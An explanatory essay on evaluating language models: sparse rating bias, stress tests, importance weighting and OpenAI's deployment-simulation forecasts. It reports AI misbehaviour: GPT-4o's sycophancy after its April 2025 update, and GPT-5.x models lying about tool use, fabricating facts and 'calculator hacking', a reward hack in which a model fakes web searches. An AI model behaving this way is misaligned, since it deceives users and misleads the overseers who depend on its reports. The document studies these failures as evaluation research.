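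The sampling rules also changed. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty about that score. By April 2026, Arena typically gave public models equal chances, with higher chances for new and leading ones. It also required a company that released a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version would be identical. But companies could still test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published permanently and for a public limit on the number of variants tested, such as three at a time.

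### The few users who leave ratings

Arena's voters come to a site built for comparing models, but very few people rate anything inside an ordinary product. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations.

People tend to click a rating when an answer delights or annoys them, so the ratings are not a random sample. A random sample would be adequate even if it were small. Suppose a product collects 100 ratings, of which 34 are positive. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, the ratings suggest that 34% of responses are satisfactory. If dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to click, the same ratings suggest that 83% are. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which case is true.

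Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployment with these two percentages, but their source is an earlier publication describing their own method. Their new evidence is a simulation. They took public data in which GPT-4 had scored the responses, treated those scores as the truth, and made the simulated users more likely to rate some topics and outcomes than others. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that used approximate knowledge of users' clicking habits was off by 4 to 13 points, while versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33. A company could learn these habits by asking a random sample of users whether the last answer they received was satisfactory, although some would not reply.

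A change in how often users click can also look like a change in quality. If a warmer tone made satisfied users twice as likely to click, the share of positive ratings in the example would rise from 34% to about 51%, even though 83% of responses would be satisfactory with either tone.

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes comparing fixed model versions. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among repeat voters, though the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so voters became harder to satisfy without changing which model they preferred.

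"Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all Arena battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved a great deal. A company's product may therefore have improved even if its thumbs-down rate stayed flat for a year. Chen and colleagues suggest continuing to collect votes on a few unchanged models, so that analysts can measure the change in raters' standards and subtract it.

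### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also use ratings to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions as a reward signal, partly because they correlate with users' longer-term satisfaction. Unlike best-of-n, this kind of training changes the model's own probabilities, so a single sampled response becomes more likely to contain whatever users reward.

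OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

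OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release:

| Source of evidence | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings used in training | Which responses users liked or disliked | Whether agreeing with the user was justified |
| Offline evaluations on prepared prompts | Generally good results | No test used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
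| A/B test, with a small group of users on the new version | Users seemed to like it | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage did not reveal sycophancy in enough detail |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing |

OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results than to the testers' doubts, so it released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the problem was that users liked some responses that were bad for them, and a larger test would have measured more precisely how much they liked the new version.

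OpenAI considers the ratings only part of the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish figures for each change's effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

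After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. Sycophancy can be tested without relying on what users like, as the audit of seven chatbots did by using paired stories instead of user ratings.

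## Choosing test prompts and measuring their overlap with real use

Testers adding a sycophancy test to a release process have to choose its prompts. They can find failures efficiently with a stress test, made up of prompts that are likely to draw flattery from the model. To estimate how often failures occur, they can instead use a representative sample, with prompts in roughly the proportions in which users send them.

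### Two failure rates for one model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both a stress test and a representative estimate for one model. The stress test uses difficult conversations from real traffic, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed response in 17.8% of the harassment cases. For the representative estimate, OpenAI took conversations broadly typical of recent traffic and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, before any filters.

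The first rate is about 320 times the second, but the two are compatible. If one turn in 300 resembled the difficult conversations and the model never failed elsewhere, a 17.8% failure rate on those turns would mean failures on about 0.06% of all turns. The stress test doesn't measure how common such turns are, so the 17.8% alone can't show how often users encounter harassment. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

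Choosing prompts because earlier models failed on them can also distort comparisons. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, with 50 failures in common. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one half the time, even though they are equally reliable. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, while new responses to a random sample of real conversations did so 92% of the time.

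Difficult prompts can also be hard to grade. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's 13.2% failure rate in the hate category to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, although its policies allow such translations.

Stress tests are still necessary because a representative sample contains few of the most dangerous requests. If 1% of traffic is adversarial, meaning that the user is trying to make the model misbehave, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about ten adversarial ones. If the model fails on 10% of adversarial prompts, there is a 35% chance that it will fail on none of those ten. With 950 adversarial prompts, a tester could estimate the failure rate to be between about 8% and 12%.

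A stress test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur recommends asking how often the same search would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptably safe one. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model, which is strong evidence of safety. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, an unsuccessful one is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. The usual headline figure, the 90% success rate against unsafe models, is the same in both cases. To measure that rate, a laboratory needs a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

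### The overlap condition

A tester with results from a stress test can try to convert them into a deployment rate by reweighting:

E_P[f] = Σ P(x) × f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = E_Q[(P/Q) × f]

E_P is the average over deployment contexts, E_Q is the average over test contexts, f is again the failure rate, and P/Q is the importance weight.

The second step divides by Q(x), so the identity requires Q(x) > 0 wherever P(x) > 0, which is the formal statement of overlap. The reverse is not required, because contexts that occur in the test but never in deployment get a weight of zero. They waste effort but do not bias the estimate.

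The condition comes from causal inference, the study of how to measure the effects of treatments and policies. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) cites Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) for it. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives a drug. A fair comparison of treated and untreated patients requires 0 < e(x) < 1 for every kind of patient. If doctors give the drug to everyone over 80, there are no untreated patients of that age to compare them with.

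If deployment and test prompts are mixed in equal numbers, and e(x) is the probability that prompt x came from deployment, then the importance weight of x is e(x)/(1 − e(x)). The reweighting identity holds only if e(x) is below 1 for every prompt.

Reweighting is also a standard tool in off-policy evaluation, which uses records collected under one decision rule to estimate what another rule would have achieved. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) used it to estimate how an online advertising system would have performed if it had placed advertisements differently. They could calculate the weights because engineers had built random choices with known probabilities into the system. Testers of language models have to estimate the weights, because nobody designed the distribution of users' prompts.

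The identity also assumes that f(x) is the same in the test and in deployment. Weights can adjust an API test to match a chat app's mix of prompts, but they cannot correct for the app's system prompt, filters or sampling settings. In the audit of seven chatbots, scores differed between the API and the interface on identical prompts.

### How many tests remain after weighting

Suppose a tester has 1,000 results, 95% of them from adversarial prompts, and wants to estimate the failure rate for a product in which 1% of prompts are adversarial.

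| Kind of prompt | Tests | Share of deployment | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 950 | 1% | 0.0105 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 99% | 19.8 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tests that would give about the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 19,602 ≈ 51

The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that results vary equally for both kinds of prompt. The table shows the loss, since the 950 adversarial tests get 1% of the weight in the estimate and the 50 ordinary ones get the other 99%. If the model fails on 10% of the adversarial prompts and none of the ordinary ones, the estimated deployment rate is 0.1%. But with no failures in 50 tests, the ordinary failure rate could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, so the deployment rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to almost 6%.

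Dividing the tests differently would help a great deal. With 500 of each kind, the effective sample size rises to about 510. The best division for estimating the overall rate makes the number of tests of each kind proportional to

P(k) × √(f(k) × (1 − f(k)))

where P(k) is the share of deployment for kind k and f(k) is its failure rate. If the tester expects failure rates of 10% and 0.1%, this gives about 87 adversarial tests and 913 ordinary ones. Adversarial prompts then make up nearly nine times their share of deployment, because failures on them are common enough to make the results more variable. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare failures, deliberately sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for it.

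An analyst can also make the weights less extreme after the tests are over. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes how raising the weights to a power makes the estimate more stable but the correction less complete. Taking the square root of each weight in the example would double the effective sample size to about 102, but adversarial prompts would then contribute 30% of the estimate instead of 1%. With true failure rates of 10% and 0.1%, the estimate would be about 3.1% when the deployment rate is 0.2%, an error too large for the added precision to be of any use.

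### Traffic with no counterpart in the tests

Weights cannot supply results for contexts that nobody tested. Suppose 2% of traffic has no counterpart in the tests, and the failure rate for the other 98%, after correct weighting, is 0.1%. If r is the unknown failure rate in the untested part, the deployment rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × r

The unknown r could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the deployment rate lies between about 0.1% and 2.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would not change this range.

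The effective sample size does not reflect the problem, because it depends only on the tests that exist. If 1,000 tests perfectly match the other 98% of traffic, their effective sample size is 1,000.

Bottou and colleagues derive a general version of this bound. The lower end is the estimate for the covered contexts, and the upper end adds the uncovered share multiplied by the worst possible result. They also treat a context as uncovered if its weight is too large to trust, and found that the fifth-largest weight in the data worked well as the limit. More tests of the same kind reduce the part of the interval's width due to sampling error, but the tester has to collect different data to reduce the part due to poor coverage.

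In the example, a tester who obtained 300 prompts from the missing 2% and found no failures could put r below about 1%, which would lower the upper end of the range from 2.1% to about 0.12%. The tester could also narrow the range by reasoning about the missing prompts. If they were in Portuguese, for example, and the tester had good reason to think that the model fails on at most 5% of Portuguese prompts, the upper end would be about 0.2%, though that figure would be only as reliable as the reason for the 5% limit.

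### Why weights are hard to estimate for text

Whole prompts seldom repeat, so a tester has to estimate weights from features such as topic, language, length and tone. This is difficult because many small differences combine into a very large one.

Suppose each prompt has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is present in 55% of deployment prompts and 45% of test prompts. A single feature barely distinguishes the two sets, since it is only 1.2 times as common in deployment. But a typical deployment prompt has 550 of the features, which makes it (55/45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million, times as common in deployment as in the test. If there were only 100 features in total, the ratio for a typical deployment prompt would be about 7.

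Strict overlap requires e(x) to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if it holds as the number of features grows, each new feature can add less and less information, on average, about which set a prompt came from. Strict overlap is less restrictive if the features are strongly correlated, as many features of text are, or if a short summary captures all the differences between the sets.

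A tester could use fewer features. Sorting only by topic makes overlap easy to achieve, but the weights then cannot correct for differences within a topic, such as what people left out of their prompts in the *ChatBench* experiment. Sorting by more features makes the prompts in each group more alike but quickly leaves groups empty. Twenty topics, ten languages, three lengths and five stages of a conversation make 3,000 groups, so a set of 1,000 tests would leave at least 2,000 of them empty.

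Testers who know which few features affect a failure can weight test prompts by those features alone. They may know this for a familiar failure, but probably not for one that nobody has seen yet.

### Categories, distances and classifiers

Since good weights are hard to obtain, researchers often settle for measuring how different two sets of prompts are. The simplest way is to compare categories. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds that benchmarks favour coding and other work that is easy to score automatically, and underrepresent much of what people do with models every day. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) sorts questions by topic, intent and form, and finds that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader knowledge they can apply and more structured explanations. Testers can use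 these comparisons to decide what kinds of prompts to add, but the comparisons miss differences within a category, including wording, missing information and earlier turns.

Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within the sets to similarity between them:

MMD² = average similarity within the tests + average similarity within real use − 2 × average similarity between the two

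It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one set's points would have to move to match the other's. MAUVE compares how the two sets are spread across groups of similar embeddings. Its score is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for sets that hardly overlap.

A MAUVE score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) randomly split English prompts from WildChat to get one, and the splits scored 0.96 on average. Comparisons between regions, such as California and Tokyo, averaged about 0.05. Some of that gap could come from a few heavy users who repeatedly send the same template, since Seegmiller and Preum found many templates among high-volume users. They also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts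 a text. It barely distinguished shifted sets from random splits, possibly because the models were trained on so much varied text.

A larger distance does not necessarily mean a larger effect on performance. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on prompts from one group and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a model trained on prompts like the ones in the test. Models trained on prompts from a different group of users lost 87% of comparisons, while models trained on older prompts lost 44%. Yet the user groups were slightly more alike (0.61 on MAUVE, a similarity measure) than the older and newer prompts (0.54). The study's design explains some of this mismatch, because in the comparison over time, the other model's training data also covered the earlier months.

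A third approach is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones and check it on prompts it has not seen. The classifier's output estimates e(x), so it can also be used to compute weights. When e(x) is near 1, small errors in the estimate change the weight a lot. An e(x) of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, while 0.99 gives a weight of 99.

If a classifier can tell test prompts from real ones with high accuracy, that is a warning sign that the two sets overlap poorly. D'Amour and colleagues show that if e(x), the probability that prompt x comes from the test set, always lies between 5% and 95%, no classifier can be right more than 95% of the time. But the classifier may rely on a harmless difference, such as test prompts ending in full stops, in which case the language model might fail equally often on both sets.

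Low accuracy doesn't show that the tests cover real use either. In the example with 2% of traffic missing from the tests, even the best possible classifier would be right only 51% of the time, because the other 98% of real prompts look just like the tests. The average distance between real and test prompts would also be small. A tester looking for missing traffic should therefore read the real prompts that the classifier finds easiest to identify and rely less on its overall score.

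A classifier can also fail because it is too simple. In a synthetic example in *WATCH* (2025), no straight line separates the old data from the new, so a logistic regression distinguishes them poorly and produces unreliable weights.

Some researchers use a classifier to make tests more realistic. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), rewriting test prompts raised the share classified as deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes had almost no effect. Nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts were still classified as tests, and rewriting cannot add kinds of requests missing from the original set.

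### Two safety benchmarks and ordinary chats

Kaur compares 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of 520 and 400 harmful requests. Kaur measures similarity by the words that prompts share and by their embeddings.

| | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Similarity between benchmarks and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

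Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to the real LMSYS queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks cover a narrow range of requests, but weaker evidence that they are far from real use. Chats about recipes, code and homework have little in common, so two random samples of ordinary chats might also have a low average similarity. Measuring how similar the LMSYS queries are to one another would settle this.

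Kaur also calculated MMD and a version of Wasserstein distance, which take the spread of both sets into account. The distances between the benchmarks and real queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, about the same as the distances between the two benchmarks (0.014 to 0.022). Kaur concludes that using both benchmarks does not show what deployment is like. That is fair, but the same figures also suggest that the two benchmarks do not largely duplicate each other.

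Kaur cautions that ordinary chats are only one part of deployment. Real traffic also includes misuse and deliberate attacks, some of them in other languages, in code or disguised as role-play. AdvBench could be far from ordinary chats but close to real attacks, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

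A clean result on such a benchmark does support a claim about requests like those it contains. If a model answers all 520 AdvBench prompts without harm, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This is useful for detecting common failures, but a test of this size can easily miss rare ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and a tester would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. Comparing two models can take even more prompts, roughly 3,700 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

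These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has m prompts and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. This would raise the upper limit after a clean result from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Weighting the results towards deployment would reduce the effective number further.

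In September 2026, OpenAI gave a related caution in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and human red-teamers. This is a reasonable use of a stress test because OpenAI compares the two models on the same difficult requests and makes no claim about how often users will see a failure.

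### Whether reweighting improves predictions

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used importance weights to predict a model's score on one coding benchmark from its results on another. They converted each prompt into an embedding, fitted a probability model to each benchmark's embeddings, and weighted each result by the ratio of the two probabilities, limiting extreme weights. They tested four CodeLlama models. One benchmark had 1,140 problems, and the other, which combined several smaller benchmarks, had 992.

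The predictions were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a model's code resembles a reference solution. The errors were about 2 points for the share of problems solved at the first attempt, which was tested only with the smallest model.

The CodeBLEU result is less impressive than it looks because there was little error to correct. Shi and colleagues also tried linear regression, which had an average error of 1.7 points. Its errors when predicting the second benchmark from the first are equal in size and opposite in sign to its errors in the other direction, as they would be if it ignored the prompts and reused the average score of the benchmark it was predicting from. If that is what happened, the two benchmarks' averages were only about 1.7 points apart, and reweighting removed about 0.6 points of error.

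The method can also make estimates much worse. When Shi and colleagues estimated the weights with a Gaussian mixture, another common probability model, the average error was about 30 points. A tester with no results from the target benchmark would have had no direct way to tell good weights from bad ones.

Both sets of prompts in this study were benchmarks, so it provides no direct evidence that reweighting can predict failures in real use. Williams and colleagues did compare predictions with real use, but they changed the source of the prompts instead of the weights. Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat, so prompts closer to deployment gave better forecasts. It is unclear how much of this gap an outside auditor could close by reweighting WildChat, because reweighting cannot add kinds of requests that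 people began making after that collection ended.

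## Replaying past conversations through a model before release

Testers do not need to estimate importance weights if they draw their test contexts directly from recent traffic. A developer with a model already in use has a large record of users' conversations and can have an unreleased model respond to them. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release. The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but in the main test they were no more accurate overall than assuming no change.

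### From a logged conversation to a forecast

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT about her deposit, gets an answer, and then writes that her landlord blames her for a stained carpet. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from the previous model's traffic. If they draw the tenant's second message, they keep the conversation up to and including it, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model, running in software that imitates the product, then writes a new response to the prefix.

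Next, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet tracked, and the researchers add any important ones to their list of categories. They then freeze the grading instructions for each category. The forecast is the share of new responses that the grader flags.

After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic. They check whether their list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast came to the real rate.

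In the notation of the failure-rate sum, the forecast combines the old model's contexts with the new model's failures:

forecast = Σ P_old(x) × f_new(x)

real rate after release = Σ P_new(x) × f_new(x)

The two are equal if the mix of contexts stays the same and the simulation reproduces f_new exactly, including the effects of the product's system prompt, tools and sampling settings.

OpenAI published an earlier version of the idea in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) cite that post for using recent production data to predict how often a new model will misbehave. They also took their categories of misaligned behaviour from the post and refined them slightly.

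### The conversations and the categories

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models:

| Model | Dates of the sample | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

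Williams and colleagues left out business and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's own employees. The forecasts therefore would not cover a tenant who uploads her tenancy agreement or a housing charity that sends one through the API.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 graded only the last response in each conversation. For misaligned behaviour, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

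### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

OpenAI could already compare models on its difficult prompts, a stress test built from cases that earlier models had handled badly. These prompts cover nine of the content categories, so the three model changes (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4) give 27 cases in which both methods predicted whether a failure would become more or less common.

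| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. This matters less to a developer, since a failure that becomes 10% more common is unlikely to change a release decision.

Three of the six wrong predictions about large changes from the difficult prompts concern extremism. None of the four models failed on any of the difficult extremism prompts, so the predicted change was zero each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. A test that no longer produces failures is a poor guide to changes in the failure rate. But a larger or harder set of extremism prompts might have done better, so these three cases are weak evidence against stress tests in general.

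In eight of the 27 cases, one method was right and the other wrong. The simulation was right in six of those eight. If the methods were equally good, it would be right in at least six about 14% of the time. This suggests that simulation predicts direction better, but the evidence is not strong and comes from only nine categories at one company.

### Predicting the rate itself

GPT-5.4 was the main test because Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for it before looking at the results. They made these forecasts by replaying GPT-5.2 conversations. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

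| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the second row, where the simulation predicted a threefold rise that a developer would want to know about before release. In the last two rows, it predicted that failures would become much less common, but they became more common.

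OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of no change would have done about as well on GPT-5.4. The published rates for that model's 20 categories give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods, and correlations of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for no change. Some failures are always about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates.

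The researchers had registered a formal comparison in advance. If the grader flags K of N responses and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which gives more weight to common failures, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

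The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI's announcement compares the two methods only on the large changes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also reports the success on large changes but not the overall result. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting only the categories with large changes guarantees that the no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each.

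Even at the same average accuracy, the simulation is still more useful than assuming no change if it sometimes correctly warns developers about a new problem, which assuming no change can never do. But developers also need to know how often such warnings are wrong, and one release with 20 categories provides too little data to estimate that rate.

### How the corrections changed the results

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

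After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They had also miscalculated the forecasts from the difficult prompts, and correcting this made those forecasts more accurate. The table shows how many categories the simulation won at each stage.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
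|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The final comparison with difficult prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts filed before the release did not pass either test.

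The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline here. To turn results on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the result to the logarithm of the real rate for three earlier models. A line has two parameters, so three points barely test whether it fits. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

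The paper reports the rates for every category, the abandoned forecasts and the direction in which each mistake skewed the results. Readers can therefore check the comparisons themselves, which makes the results easier to trust.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) the real rate after release. Then

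r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures prefix shift, because the same model answers in the same simulation and only the source of the conversations differs. The second measures environment fidelity, because it compares one model's simulated and real responses to the same traffic. The two can cancel, so if the new conversations double the real rate of a failure and the simulation doubles the rate it measures, the forecast will be right by accident.

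The largest errors came mostly from flaws in how the environment was simulated. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so flaws in the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since addressed. This could plausibly explain the miss on calculator hacking, which depends on how the product offers the model its browser.

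If this is right, it is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. The developer can also check the simulation before a release by replaying the old model's conversations through that same model, whose real rates it already knows.

Using such a check to correct the forecast is less reliable. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in reality. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. For sexual content, the same correction would have lowered the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real 110.2.

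The prefix shift may not be as small for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same app, and people probably used them similarly. Rates also varied from week to week under a single model, which is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available.

### Calculator hacking and the smallest failure an audit can find

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

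The researchers later audited a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and concluded that it would have revealed the behaviour before release, so replaying old conversations can bring out a failure that the old model did not have. This is limited evidence that audits will find the next failure, because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

Finding a behaviour is also easier than predicting its rate. The GPT-5.4 forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2. If the forecast came from 200,000 conversations, it was based on about three flagged responses. With so few, the simulated rate could plausibly have been as high as 4.4 per 100,000, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

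The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. To set that rate, they assumed their audit would recognise any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The rate had to be high enough to produce more than ten appearances on average, because a behaviour that averaged ten would appear fewer than ten times in about 46% of samples.

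They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. Each behaviour could therefore have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

P(fewer than 10 sightings) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

For rare events, the number of sightings approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which meets this condition when the expected number is 20. With 700,000 responses, the limit is

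20/700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new behaviour, which supports the prediction, but the 700,000 responses date from after the release. With 200,000 conversations, about as many as in the GPT-5.2 sample, the same rule gives a limit of 0.01%.

The limit also depends heavily on the assumption about the audit. If the audit recognised only half of the cases and still needed ten, the limit would double. Even at a rate of 0.0029%, failures would occur about 74,000 times a day across the 2.6 billion daily messages that ChatGPT's consumer plans received in June 2025, though the reasoning models in the study handled only some of ChatGPT's traffic.

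### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat response can often be regenerated from text alone. Replaying a coding agent's conversation is harder because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

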